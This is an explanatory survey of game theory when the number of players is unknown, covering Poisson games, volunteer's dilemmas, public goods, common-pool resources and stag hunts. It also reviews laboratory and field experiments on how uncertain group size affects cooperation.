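# Cooperation when the number of players is unknown

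## What changes when players do not know how many others there are?

In game theory, population uncertainty means not knowing how many players are in the game. It is common in practice. Bidders in an online auction cannot see who else is bidding, villagers who share a fishing ground do not know how many boats come at night, and governments that have signed an arms treaty cannot be sure that nobody is building the weapons in secret. Yet Hillenbrand and Winter (2018) point out in *Volunteering under population uncertainty* that, with very few exceptions, work on cooperation assumes common knowledge of who the players are and how many there are, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on.

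In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A theorist describes it by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff (a number for how good the outcome is) each player gets from every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's full plan of action given what they know, and it may include chance, as in "cooperate with probability 0.3". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own, though the outcome may be bad for everyone.

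The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Defecting gives a player one point more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

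A public good creates a similar problem in a larger group. It is something, like a clean river, that everybody enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose each unit a member contributes returns 0.4 units to every member. The contributor loses 0.6 units, but a group of five receives 2 units in total. A group of two receives only 0.8 units, so the contribution leaves the group as a whole worse off. Whether cooperation benefits the group can therefore depend on the number of players.

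Population uncertainty is doubt about how many players there are, and it is easy to confuse with other kinds of doubt. Suppose ten licensed boats share a fishing ground. A skipper may not know how much the other nine will catch, which is doubt about their choices. She may also not know whether they care about next year's stock, which is doubt about their motives. Game theorists model doubt about motives by giving each player a private "type" that the others know only as a probability. Under population uncertainty, the skipper does not know whether there are nine other boats or fourteen. Even if she questioned the nine skippers and inspected all their nets, she would not know whether other boats were fishing there.

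Announcing the number of players does not always help, because people can fake it. Zeng (2025), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, studies sellers who pose as extra bidders. A seller can do this when nobody knows the true number of buyers; if everyone knew it, a surplus bidder would reveal the deception. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, buyers bid higher when they believe they face more rivals. Zeng's remedy is to conceal the number of bidders, which removes the seller's reason to inflate it.

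### Ways of modelling an unknown number

The models differ mainly in how much the players know about how many others there are. In the simplest, everyone knows the pool of potential players, and chance determines which of them take part. For example, twenty firms could bid for a contract, and each will do so with probability one quarter. Bernhard and Deschamps (2016), in *Dynamic equilibrium in games with randomly arriving players*, list this as one of three established approaches, alongside Poisson games and games with infinitely many players.

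If the number of players has a known upper limit, doubt about how many there are can be treated as ordinary doubt about types, by listing absent players as "dummies" whose actions affect nobody. Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* (2004) shows that if there is no upper limit, no way of picking players from a numbered list can give them all the same belief about how many others there are. Players who are otherwise alike would have to disagree because of their places on the list.

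Poisson games need no list. The economist Roger Myerson introduced them, and Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, gives the general theory. The players know only the average number of participants, $m$, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-m} m^n}{n!}$$

If the number of players follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, the chance of no players is 0.7 percent, the chance of exactly five is 17.5 percent, and the chance of ten or more is about 3 percent. This distribution arises when many candidates each have a small, independent chance of taking part. For example, a thousand firms with a half-percent chance each give almost the same probabilities. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that, under suitable conditions, games with such independent candidates converge to Poisson games,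 which helps justify the Poisson assumption.

The independence assumption in Poisson games fails if, for example, one entrant's success draws in five imitators. The number of players then varies more than a Poisson count does. Milchtaich's random-player games allow for this, because the number of players can follow any distribution with a finite average and the presence of one type can make another more or less likely. The calculations are harder, though, and most applied work stays with Poisson. For example, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models an unknown number of hackers racing to find flaws in software. It uses the Poisson distribution for convenience and argues that the results hold for other distributions too.

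Players may know only an upper limit on the number of players, with no probabilities for the possible numbers. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz study this case in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*. Each user of a shared resource guards against the worst case. More users always mean higher costs in this setting, so everybody behaves as if the limit were the true number.

In one example, two drivers choose between a short road, where the trip takes as many minutes as there are users, and a long road, where it takes one minute longer for the same number of users. If they know there are just two of them, both take the short road and spend 2 minutes each. If they know only that there are at most three drivers, each takes the short road with probability 3/4, and the expected travel time falls to 1.875 minutes. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that when travel time rises linearly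 with the number of users, knowing only an upper limit on the number of drivers never leaves them worse off and usually leaves them better off. This happens because informed drivers crowd the better road too much, and overestimating the traffic spreads them out. The result concerns congestion, and there is no reason to expect it in games where cooperation depends on many people turning up.

All these models treat the game as happening at a single moment. Bernhard and Deschamps instead let players arrive over time. At each step at most one newcomer arrives, with a known probability, and the players see how many are present but don't know how many more will come.

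A harder case is the player whom nobody has thought of. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to an eleventh boat has population uncertainty and can act on it, but someone who has never thought of that boat has no probability to adjust. Feinberg models this by giving each player their own view of the game, which may leave out another player's actions or a third player entirely, and a view of how the others see it. Such cases are not equivalent to ordinary incomplete information in which the unimagined player has a probability of zero. Feinberg finds that a translation into incomplete information exists, but it does not preserve the equilibria, so it can predict different behaviour. The rest of the theory here concerns players who know that they may have missed someone.

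### Being in the game is evidence of its size

A person who finds herself in a game of unknown size has already learned something about that size. In an extreme example from Milchtaich, there is either one player or a million identical ones, with equal probability. An outsider should assign each case a probability of one half, but a player should put the odds that there are others at a million to one, because a million people would be in her position in one case and only one in the other. Milchtaich argues that the textbook model gets this wrong because it assigns each player beliefs in every possible state of the world, including states in which that player does not exist.

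The arithmetic is easier to follow with small groups. Suppose that groups of 2 and of 10 are equally likely and that an organiser draws the members at random from one large pool of $N$ people. Any given person's chance of being in the group is $2/N$ if it is small and $10/N$ if it is large. Someone who does get drawn should therefore put 10/12, or about 83 percent, on the group of ten. The general rule, which both Milchtaich and Zeng state, is that a player's probability for a total of $n$ players is

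$$\frac{n \, P(n)}{m}$$

where $P(n)$ is the outsider's probability and $m$ the outsider's average. Here $m$ is 6, and 10 × ½ ÷ 6 again gives 10/12.

An outsider thus expects 6 members, while a member expects 8⅔, including herself. The difference equals the variance of the group size divided by its mean (16/6 in this example). A mean-preserving spread, which makes group size more uncertain without changing its average, therefore leads players to expect a larger group. An experimenter who compares a group known to have six members with one whose size is uncertain but averages six may be changing both the uncertainty and the group size that players expect.

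Whether the correction applies depends on how people came to be in the game. Suppose an experimenter has sixty subjects in a laboratory and tosses one coin to decide whether to split them all into pairs or all into groups of ten. Everyone plays in both cases, so being in a group is no evidence of its size, and each subject should still put the probability of being in a group of ten at one half. If the experimenter instead splits them into five pairs and five groups of ten, fifty of the sixty subjects are in the larger groups, and the probability is again 10/12.

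A player weights each possible group size by the chance that they would be playing if the group had that size. For somebody who would be playing anyway, such as the founding member of a treaty or the oldest firm in a market, that chance is one for every size, so the weighting has no effect. They learn nothing from their own presence about the number of hidden players (participants whose existence or activity the others have not detected).

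### What the Poisson assumption buys

With a Poisson count, the correction for being in the game adds exactly one to the expected total, the player herself. If an outsider expects six players in all, each player expects six others. A player's beliefs about the others therefore match an outsider's beliefs about the whole game, which Myerson calls environmental equivalence. By the rule above, a player gives probability $(n+1)P(n+1)/m$ to having $n$ companions. For this to equal $P(n)$ at every $n$, each probability must be $m/(n+1)$ times the one before it, and only the Poisson distribution has that pattern. In the pool of twenty firms, by contrast, an outsider expects 5 bidders while a bidder expects 4.75 others, because she has used up one of the twenty places.

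Environmental equivalence also requires the players to know the average number of participants. Suppose the average is either 2 or 10, with equal probability, and the participants come from one large pool. A participant should then assign probability 10/12 to an average of 10, just as before, so the property fails. Doubt about hidden players is often of this kind, because people disagree about the average itself.

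The other useful property is decomposition. If each player in a Poisson game independently belongs to one category or another, the count in each category is Poisson, and the counts are independent. Suppose twelve boats come out on an average night and each has a one-in-six chance of being a poacher. The number of poachers is then Poisson with mean 2, the number of honest boats is Poisson with mean 10, and the chance of a night without poachers is $e^{-2}$, about 14 percent. Counting fourteen honest boats does not change that chance. It would if the skippers knew that there were fifteen boats in total, or if a good season brought out more of both kinds, so independence is a strong assumption that can easily be false.

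*Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) applies both properties to a game about joining an online platform. Staying out is worth 0.6. Joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. One person in seven is an enthusiast who always joins, one in seven is a sceptic who never does, and the other five in seven choose whether to join.

If all the undecided join, the number of other people on the platform is Poisson with mean $6m/7$, and joining is better than staying out once $m$ exceeds about 1.07. If the undecided all stay out, only the enthusiasts are left, with mean $m/7$, and joining is better only when $m$ exceeds about 6.41. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria. This changes if nobody knows $m$ exactly and each person has a slightly different estimate of it. A person whose estimate is at the switching point cannot count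 on the others having higher estimates. As the errors shrink, only one equilibrium remains, in which the undecided join if $m$ is above roughly 2. So people with the same payoffs can make opposite choices because they expect different numbers of other people.

### Why nobody can have a role

Suppose four neighbours share a blocked drain, and any one of them could clear it for everyone. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. The neighbours can agree that the one at the bottom of the street will do it, which works because they all know who she is. This agreement is an equilibrium if she would rather clear the drain than live with the flooding.

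In a game with population uncertainty, the players may be unable to single out one person to act. Myerson argues that two individuals of the same type have no commonly known attributes by which the others could tell them apart, so the others cannot expect them to behave differently. Theorists therefore look for symmetric equilibria, in which every player of a type uses the same strategy. The players may still act differently if the strategy involves chance. If each of exactly four neighbours clears the drain with probability 0.3, nobody clears it 24 percent of the time. If the number of neighbours is Poisson with an average of four and they keep to the same strategy, that rises to 30 percent.

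Players who do not know how many others there are also cannot use strategies that depend on the exact number. Kalai and Shmaya (2013), in *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, give the example of drivers who all keep right when their number is even and left when it is odd. This is an equilibrium if the drivers know their number, but they cannot follow it otherwise. Kalai and Shmaya build their theory on strategies that work whatever the number is. These come close to true equilibria only when there are many players, so they are a poor guide to a game among five or six.

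The symmetry applies only to players whom the others cannot tell apart. Players of different types, such as licensed and unlicensed boats, may follow different strategies, and in Milchtaich's framework a type can represent one particular individual. Three known parties who suspect that others exist can therefore divide the work among themselves as they like. They can predict what a hidden player of a given type would do, but they cannot assign that player a share of the work.

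## Do people contribute more when the size of the group is unknown?

When a group cannot single out one person to do a job, each member has to choose a probability of doing it. The simplest game of this kind is the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985 and which describes the neighbours with the blocked drain. Everyone in the group gets a benefit $b$ if at least one member volunteers. Each volunteer bears a cost $c$, which is smaller than $b$, and a second volunteer adds no further benefit.

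A volunteer ends up with $b - c$ whatever the others do. Someone who holds back gets $b$ if another member volunteers and nothing otherwise. In a symmetric equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, because if one were better, everybody would switch to it. Holding back saves $c$ but puts $b$ at risk, so the chance that nobody else volunteers has to equal $c/b$. If each of the $n-1$ others volunteers with probability $p$, then

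$$(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

Suppose volunteering costs 0.4 of the benefit. In a group known to have three members, each volunteers with a probability of about 0.37, and the job goes undone 25 percent of the time because nobody volunteers. With five members, the probability that each volunteers drops to 0.20, and the job goes undone 32 percent of the time, even though more people could do it.

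If the players do not know the size of the group, the chance that nobody else volunteers becomes an average over the possible sizes. With $h(n)$ as the probability that a player gives to a group of $n$, Hillenbrand and Winter derive the condition

$$\frac{c}{b} = \sum_n h(n)(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If a group is equally likely to have one, three or five members, its average size is still three. If everyone still volunteered with probability 0.37, the chance that nobody else volunteers would be 100 percent for a person alone, 40 percent in a group of three and 16 percent in a group of five. The average of these is 52 percent, well above the 40 percent at which volunteering and holding back are equally good. People therefore volunteer more, and the two options are equally good again when each person volunteers with probability of about 0.59. The job then goes undone about 17 percent of the time, compared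 with 25 percent when the group is known to have three members.

The effect arises because the chance that nobody else will act, $(1-p)^{n-1}$, falls steeply at first as the group grows and then flattens out. Going from three members to one raises that chance by 60 percentage points, while going from three to five lowers it by only 24. Hillenbrand and Winter prove that, for this reason, a mean-preserving spread in the group's size never lowers the equilibrium rate of volunteering. If the cost were less than a third of the benefit, the one-in-three chance of being alone would be enough to make everybody volunteer for certain.

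Players are no better off when the group's size is unknown, though. As long as they randomise, volunteering and holding back have the same expected payoff, and volunteering yields $b-c$, so each player can expect $b-c$ either way. The cost of more players volunteering when one would be enough cancels the gain from fewer failures.

### Volunteering in the laboratory and at work

Hillenbrand and Winter tested the prediction on 438 people in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Each person played once, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of volunteering of either €4 or €5. Some knew they were in a group of three. Others knew only that three group sizes were equally likely: two, three or four members (low uncertainty), or one, three or five (high uncertainty). Subjects set their probability of volunteering by choosing how many of the 100 balls in a virtual urn were blue, and a blue draw committed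 them to volunteer. The experimenters split everyone in a session into groups of the same size, so a subject's presence in a group was no evidence of its size.

| Possible group sizes | Predicted, cost €4 | Observed, cost €4 | Predicted, cost €5 | Observed, cost €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 29% | 41% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 39% | 52% | 31% | 53% |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 59% | 63% | 39% | 58% |

With the two cost levels pooled, 41 percent volunteered when the group size was certain, 53 percent when uncertainty was low, and 61 percent when it was high. Both increases over the known size are highly significant. Their direction matches the theory, but much else in the results does not. In theory, the extra euro of cost should have noticeably reduced volunteering, but it had no detectable effect. Going from a certain three to "two, three or four" should have raised volunteering by two or three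 percentage points, but raised it by twelve. Going from low to high uncertainty should have had the larger effect, but that increase was only weakly significant. Only 31 of the 438 subjects chose a probability within five percentage points of the equilibrium.

The proposed mechanism had less support than the prediction. In the theory, people volunteer more because they fear that nobody else will. Hillenbrand and Winter asked subjects to imagine the same situation a hundred times and say how often no one else in their group would volunteer. The answers did not differ between subjects who knew the size of their group and those who did not. Subjects who gave higher numbers, and so thought their own choice more critical, volunteered less. This is puzzling in a game where one volunteer is enough. It also conflicts with older work on public goods, including Au, Chen and Komorita's *A Probabilistic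 Model of Criticality in a Sequential Public Good Dilemma* (1998), which treats being critical as a reason to contribute.

Hillenbrand and Winter attribute this to conditional cooperation, meaning that many people do their part if they expect others to do theirs, even when a second contribution is wasted. Subjects in groups of uncertain size also thought a higher rate of volunteering was appropriate (about 60 percent, against 54) and reported less selfish motives. Uncertainty may therefore have raised volunteering by changing what people thought they ought to do. That part of the analysis was exploratory, and the difference in what people thought appropriate was borderline significant.

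A later field experiment gives another reason to doubt the mechanism. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, hired more than 2,000 people on an online labour market to rate user comments. They then told each worker that everyone in the team would get a €0.90 bonus if at least one member rated another batch. Workers knew whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. With a cost of volunteering equal to 0.4 of the benefit, the formula gives volunteering rates of 37, 3 and 0.3 percent. The observed rates were between 51 and 55 percent and did not differ significantly.

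The workers did respond to incentives, since fewer volunteered when the extra work was unpaid and more did when the bonus depended on them alone. They were also more likely to volunteer if they expected a teammate to, as in Bonn. In further experiments, Hillenbrand and colleagues found that the result depended on the task. If people ignore a hundredfold difference in a team's known size, they seem unlikely to respond to the spread of possible sizes in the way the equation requires.

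### Public goods that grow with each contribution

With most public goods, every contribution adds something. Kim (2017), in *Population Uncertainty in Voluntary Contributions of Public Goods*, studies a group in which each member can keep a unit of money or give it to a common project. If the members give $G$ in total, each of them receives $f(G)$ from the project. One more unit costs the giver 1 and returns $f'(G)$ to that same giver, so a selfish member stops when the expected return has fallen to 1. If all members give the same amount $g$, the conditions for a known size $m$ and for an uncertain size with average $m$ are

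$$f'(mg) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[f'(ng)\right] = 1$$

Jensen's inequality links the two. For any convex curve (one that bends upwards, like a hanging chain), the average of the curve's values is at least as high as its value at the average point. If $f'$ is convex, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f'(ng)\right] \ge f'(mg)$$

If people gave what is right for a group of known size $m$, they would expect another unit to return more than it cost, so they would give more.

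With logarithmic returns, $f(G) = a \ln G$, the return on another unit is $a/G$ and the equilibrium contribution is $a$ times the average of $1/n$. In a group of six, each member gives $a/6$. If the group instead has three or nine members with equal probability, the average of 1/3 and 1/9 is 2/9, so each gives $2a/9$, a third more. The possibility of a small group raises contributions more than the possibility of a large group lowers them, because another unit adds more when the total is small.

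Uncertainty about the size of the group raises contributions only if returns diminish at a slowing rate, as they do for logarithms and square roots. If $f$ is quadratic, returns diminish at a constant rate, so $f'$ is a straight line and uncertainty has no effect. Uncertainty also has no effect if returns are linear, as with a project that pays every member 0.4 for each unit given, because the return on a contribution is then the same in a group of any size.

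Kim ran the experiment in 2017 with 156 students at the University of California, Irvine. In each of twenty rounds, they had new partners and divided ten tokens between themselves and a group account. Half of the design used linear returns and half used logarithmic ones. Within each half, some subjects knew they were in a group of six, and others knew only that their group was equally likely to have three or nine members.

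With logarithmic returns, subjects contributed 27.6 percent of their tokens when the group size was uncertain and 24.0 percent when it was known. The difference over all twenty rounds was not significant in Kim's regression. But contributions fell more slowly under uncertainty, and in the last ten rounds the difference was significant, at 24.4 percent against 17.0 percent. With linear returns, subjects contributed 33.3 percent under uncertainty and 28.7 percent with a known size over all twenty rounds, and this difference was not significant.

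This result supports the theory only weakly. In the last ten rounds the gap was 5.6 points with linear returns and 7.4 points with logarithmic returns, too close to establish that the shape of the returns made the difference. The observed gap is also larger than the model predicts. The group account returned $30 \ln(G+1)$ and each token kept returned 10, so selfish players would give 3.3 percent of their tokens in a group of six and about 4.1 percent when the size could be three or nine. (Kim reports 7.3 percent for the uncertain case, but that figure does not follow from these payoffs.) Most of what people gave therefore had some other motive, such as the satisfaction of giving, which the model assumes does not depend on group size.

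Hillenbrand and Winter cite a 2016 draft by Kim as showing that uncertainty about group size reduces contributions to a linear public good. But the 2017 paper, based on sessions held that spring, found no significant change.

In both laboratories, people chose without seeing what others did. Kim argues that contributions would fall if people gave in turn and could count the earlier givers. Suppose the group is equally likely to have two or ten people, and returns are logarithmic. If everyone chooses at once, each person gives $0.3a$, for a total of $3a$ when there are ten. If they choose in turn, the third person knows there are ten and gives at most $0.1a$, as does everyone after, so the total is no more than $1.4a$. Kim adds that people may instead imitate earlier givers, in which case publishing the count would increase contributions.

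There is some evidence for imitation. Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, studied groups of four in which everyone knew the group's size but, in some sessions, players did not know their place in the order. In theory, a selfish player who might be early has a reason to contribute so that later players will follow, unless she knows that she is last. Contributions were highest when subjects did not know their place and saw only the previous player's choice. About a quarter of the subjects behaved as the theory predicts, and most of the others gave unconditionally or gave if others had.

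### Projects that need several contributors

Some projects fail unless enough people join. In McBride's (2003) examples, residents asking City Hall for a traffic signal and plotters planning a coup don't know how many supporters they need. People face a similar problem when they know how many are needed but not how many could join.

The same uncertainty that raised volunteering from 37 to 59 percent when one person was enough can reduce it from 100 percent to zero when the project needs three contributors. Suppose the cost is still 0.4 of the benefit, the possible sizes are still one, three and five, and nobody gets their cost back if the project fails. In a group known to have three members, it is an equilibrium for everyone to contribute, because each knows the project would fail without them. If the size is uncertain and everyone contributes, a contribution makes a difference only in a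 group of three, because a person alone can't complete the project and a group of five can do without any one member. A one-in-three chance of making a difference is not worth 0.4 of the benefit. That chance is no higher when people contribute at a lower rate, so the only symmetric equilibrium left is for nobody to contribute.

Whether uncertainty about group size raises contributions depends on how the value of one more contribution changes with the number of other contributors. In the volunteer's dilemma and in Kim's logarithmic game, that value is highest when there are few other contributors and falls along a convex curve, so spreading out the possible sizes raises its average. With a threshold of three, the value is zero unless exactly two others contribute, so the effect of uncertainty depends on whether it makes that case more or less likely. Uncertainty can help with a threshold too.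 For example, if a project needs two contributors and the group has two, three or four members rather than exactly three, the higher of the two equilibrium contribution rates rises from 72 to 82 percent.

Ioannou and Makris (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, tested a case in which theory predicts that uncertainty about the group's size does harm. Students received £12 and could pay a non-refundable £9 for a prize of £12.50, which they got only if at least 16 people paid. In a second version the fee was £10 and the threshold 15. Some students knew that there were exactly 17 players. For others the number came from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 17, which the experimenters displayed as a roulette wheel with slots of unequal size. They ran the sessions over the internet so that nobody could count the players.

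With 17 known players, everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria. When the number follows a Poisson distribution, a player who expects all the others to pay still has only about a 72 percent chance that there are enough of them. The expected value of the £12.50 is then £8.99, a penny less than the fee, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay. Half of the students paid when the number was certain (34 of 68), and about 5 percent paid when it was uncertain (4 of 84). This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments.

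However, Ioannou and Makris chose the numbers so that uncertainty would just rule out cooperation in theory. With a threshold of 8, a Poisson group would almost always have enough players, and everyone paying would remain an equilibrium. With a threshold of 18, a group known to have 17 members could never succeed, while a player in the Poisson group would have a 53 percent chance that there were enough others. Uncertainty therefore does the most damage to projects that need nearly all the expected players, and it can make success possible for projects that need more players than expected. Hillenbrand and Winter cite an earlier version of this study as finding no effect on a non-linear public good, but the working paper by Ioannou and Makris also concerns coordination games.

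An experiment published by Au in 2004 had a similar result, according to Hillenbrand and Winter. Subjects decided one after another whether to give to a project that needed several contributors. They gave less when they did not know the size of the group, and some held back because they feared the group was too small.

### Taking from a shared resource

Cooperation can also mean taking less, as when several boats fish the same ground. In experiments on this problem, each group member requests an amount from a common pool. If the total requests exceed the pool, nobody gets anything.

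The first such experiment on group size was Au and Ngai's (2003), as described in *How Many of Us Are There?* (de Kwaadsteniet, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008). Some groups knew that they had five members, and others knew only that they had between three and seven. Groups that were uncertain of their size overused the shared pool less often. Anwar and Georgalos cite this as evidence that uncertainty promotes cooperation, but part of the effect may have come from players seeing how much earlier players had taken. When players could choose when to move, those who did not know the group's size waited to find out.

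De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues removed that possibility by having everyone choose at once. Students at Leiden University could ask for any number of coins from a pool of 500, once in a group of five and once in a group of two to eight, with each size equally likely. A questionnaire had already sorted them into "prosocials", who prefer outcomes that are good and equal for everybody, and "proselfs", who prefer to do well themselves.

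In the group of five, both types asked for about 95 coins, close to the equal share of 100. When the size was uncertain, prosocials asked for 73 coins on average, while proselfs asked for 100, which was not a significant change. In a second experiment with 78 students, again only prosocials took less, going from 97.5 coins to 85. Proselfs went from 105 to 123, and the average over all students stayed at about 100. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues argue that people who know the group size have an obvious rule to follow, which is to divide the pool equally, and that people who don't know it fall back on their own dispositions.

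People also held back less than they needed to. To maximise its expected earnings, a group should act as if it had eight members, with each asking for about 62 coins. If everybody asked for 73, the pool would survive with six members but not with seven.

Theory is somewhat more favourable to uncertainty about group size when players draw on a common resource. *Group size uncertainty in common pool resource dilemmas* (Otsubo, 2025) finds that it lowers the probability that players destroy the resource. In another experiment, *Threshold and Group Size Uncertainty in Common-pool Resources*, expected earnings were higher when uncertainty about group size was low than when it was high or absent. People give more in Kim's game because the group might be small, whereas here they have reason to take less because it might be large, and everyone loses everything if the group takes even one coin too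 many.

### When possible players raise the average

The main experiments all keep the average group size fixed. They compare a known group size of three with a range of one to five, five with two to eight, six with either three or nine, and 17 with a Poisson distribution with a mean of 17. This isolates the effect of uncertainty. But when people are unsure about hidden players, they usually know of some players and suspect there may be more, which raises the average size they expect as well as the spread.

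In the volunteer's dilemma, a larger average group size makes each member less likely to volunteer, while uncertainty around that average has the opposite effect. Suppose that volunteering costs 40 percent of the benefit, and that a group once known to have three members is now equally likely to have three or five. Increasing the known size from three to four would reduce each member's probability of volunteering from 37 to 26 percent. Making the size three or five, instead of exactly four, raises that probability to only 28 percent. Overall, the chance that nobody volunteers is 29 percent, compared with 25 percent when the group was known to have three members.

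A similar shift occurs when being in the group leads people to expect a larger one, as it does when an organiser draws the members at random from a large pool. If the drawn group is equally likely to have one, three or five members, each volunteers with a probability of 31 percent, less than in a group known to have three. In Kim's game with logarithmic returns, the larger expected group exactly cancels the effect of the spread in possible sizes, and each person gives what they would give in a group of six.

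## What if a single hidden defector can undo everyone's restraint?

In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them work together, though each could catch a hare alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) uses a general version in which everyone who hunts gets 1 if at least $t$ people hunt and −1 otherwise, while anyone who stays at home gets 0. If $t$ is two or more, there is an equilibrium in which everybody hunts and another in which nobody does. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by abandoning a hunt that is going to succeed, so the only reason to stay at home is doubt about whether enough others will hunt.

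In a group known to have ten members, "at least nine must join" and "at most one may stay out" are the same condition, but they differ when the number of players is unknown. Villagers who need twenty signatures on a petition can count the signatures, and extra villagers can only help. Now suppose the villagers agree to leave a fishing ground alone until the stock recovers. This is restraint, which means holding back from something that benefits the person who does it but harms everyone. If the stock recovers only when nobody fishes, extra villagers can only do harm, because each is another person who might fish. Counting the boats in harbour will not reveal a hidden defector. A hidden defector is a hidden player, or a known party acting in secret, who does what the others have agreed not to do.

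### When enough others must join

De Sinopoli and colleagues model an online platform as a stag hunt with a Poisson-distributed number of players. One player in seven is an enthusiast and five in seven are undecided. An undecided player gets 0.6 for staying out, 1 for joining if someone else also joins, and 0 for joining alone.

The undecided all stay out if the average number of people, $m$, is below about 1.07, and they all join if it is above about 6.41. Between these values there are three equilibria: all of them join, none of them do, or each joins with a probability that makes joining and staying out equally good (23 percent if $m$ is 3). De Sinopoli and colleagues show that all three pass a test of the kind theorists often use to discard equilibria that small mistakes would upset.

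If each person has a slightly different estimate of $m$, only one outcome remains. Someone whose estimate is clearly below 1.07 stays out whatever she expects the others to do. Someone whose estimate is just above 1.07 expects many of the others to have lower estimates and stay out, so she stays out too, which gives people with slightly higher estimates a reason to do the same. A similar chain of reasoning runs downwards from 6.41, above which joining is best whatever the others do. The two chains meet at a single estimate, below which people stay out and above which they join.

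A person whose estimate lies exactly at that point does not know how it ranks among the others. If there are $y$ other undecided people, the number of them with higher estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $y$, so the chance that none of them joins is $1/(y+1)$. Averaging this over the Poisson number of undecided people, and multiplying by the chance that there are no enthusiasts, gives her chance of being alone on the platform:

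$$e^{-m/7} \times \frac{1-e^{-5m/7}}{5m/7}$$

When $m$ is 2, this is 0.75 × 0.53, or 40 percent. Joining is then worth 0.6, the same as staying out, so 2 is the switching point.

The selected outcome is not always the better one. With an average of 1.5 people, if all the undecided joined, joining would be worth 0.72 to each of them, but they stay out. The switching point rises to 2.7 if staying out is worth 0.7, and to 4.4 if a member needs two others for company. It falls to 1.7 if the share of enthusiasts doubles and the share of undecided people shrinks to match. De Sinopoli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a protest that may become a riot. The undecided join in if they expect a large enough crowd, partly because a large crowd probably contains more activists who will riot whatever happens.

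The argument requires that people can learn nothing about their own rank from their estimates. It doesn't cover someone who knows she is usually more optimistic than the others, or a group that has just heard a public announcement of $m$.

Experimental evidence suggests that people in larger groups are more willing to participate when the number of participants needed stays the same. Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, had 150 people play a stag hunt online in groups of 10 or 20. Those who participated won €8 if their number exceeded an announced threshold, and nothing otherwise. Those who stayed out had a 50 percent chance of winning €8, or 75 percent in one version.

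| Threshold as a share of the group | Group of 20 | Group of 10 | Group of 20, staying out wins 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% participated | 97% | 98% |
| 40% | 90% | 93% | 82% |
| 60% | 72% | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% | 37% | 29% |

With a threshold of eight people, 37 percent participated in groups of 10 and 90 percent in groups of 20. When the threshold was the same share of the group, participation was similar in both sizes. This suggests that people think in proportions, which they can't do if they don't know the size of the group. The participation rates are probably somewhat high, because the screen had "participate" selected in advance.

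### When nobody may defect

The effect of numbers reverses when one defection is enough to undo everyone's restraint. *Contagious Strategies Implement Confession in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Kalai, 2023) gives an example based on American racketeering trials. A prosecutor privately offers each of ten guilty conspirators a deal. If all ten deny the crime, the court declares them innocent and they go free, which is worth 1 to each. If anyone confesses, those who confessed avoid jail, which is worth 0, and those who denied it get five years, which is worth −5.

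Everyone denying and everyone confessing are both equilibria, and all ten suspects prefer the first. But a suspect should deny only if she is at least five-sixths (83 percent) sure that nobody else will confess. If she has one accomplice, his chance of denying must be at least 83 percent, and if she has nine who decide independently, each one's chance must be at least 98 percent.

Kalai and Kalai measure this difference by an equilibrium's critical mass, the smallest number of players who, if they all follow the equilibrium, have no reason to deviate, whatever the others do. Confession has a critical mass of two, because a suspect who knows one other person is confessing should always confess. Denial has a critical mass of ten. In the stag hunt, the critical mass of hunting is the threshold $t$.

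Critical mass depends on the payoffs, so a government can change it. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, 100,000 citizens each decide whether to rebel, and the government jails one randomly chosen rebel for a day. A rebel gets 2 if free and −1 if jailed, so rebellion is worthwhile once there are two rebels. If the government instead jails up to 100 rebels for a year each, a jailed rebel gets −365, and rebellion is not worthwhile until there are 18,350 rebels.

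De Sinopoli and colleagues adapt the conspiracy to a Poisson number of suspects, each with a slightly different estimate of the average. The selected outcome is that everyone denies if the expected number is small and everyone confesses if it is large. With Kalai's payoffs, "large" turns out to be very small. If hardly anyone is certain to confess, the switching point is where

$$\frac{1-e^{-m}}{m} = \frac{5}{6}$$

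which gives an average of about 0.38 suspects. Had all the suspects known the average exactly, and had none been certain to confess, universal denial would have been an equilibrium at any size. Small differences between their estimates are enough to rule it out in any real conspiracy.

Denial fares much better under traditional game theory. As Kalai acknowledges, denial is better for every suspect, no group of suspects could gain by abandoning it together, and it survives the standard test in which each player makes a mistake with a vanishingly small probability. Kalai objects that the defections suspects fear are much more likely than that. The number of players matters because a 2 percent chance that each accomplice defects is negligible with one accomplice but decisive with nine. However, Kalai's analysis assumes that the suspects decide only once and at the same time. In real trials the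 first to talk usually gets the best deal, and Kalai notes that moving in sequence can change the incentives drastically.

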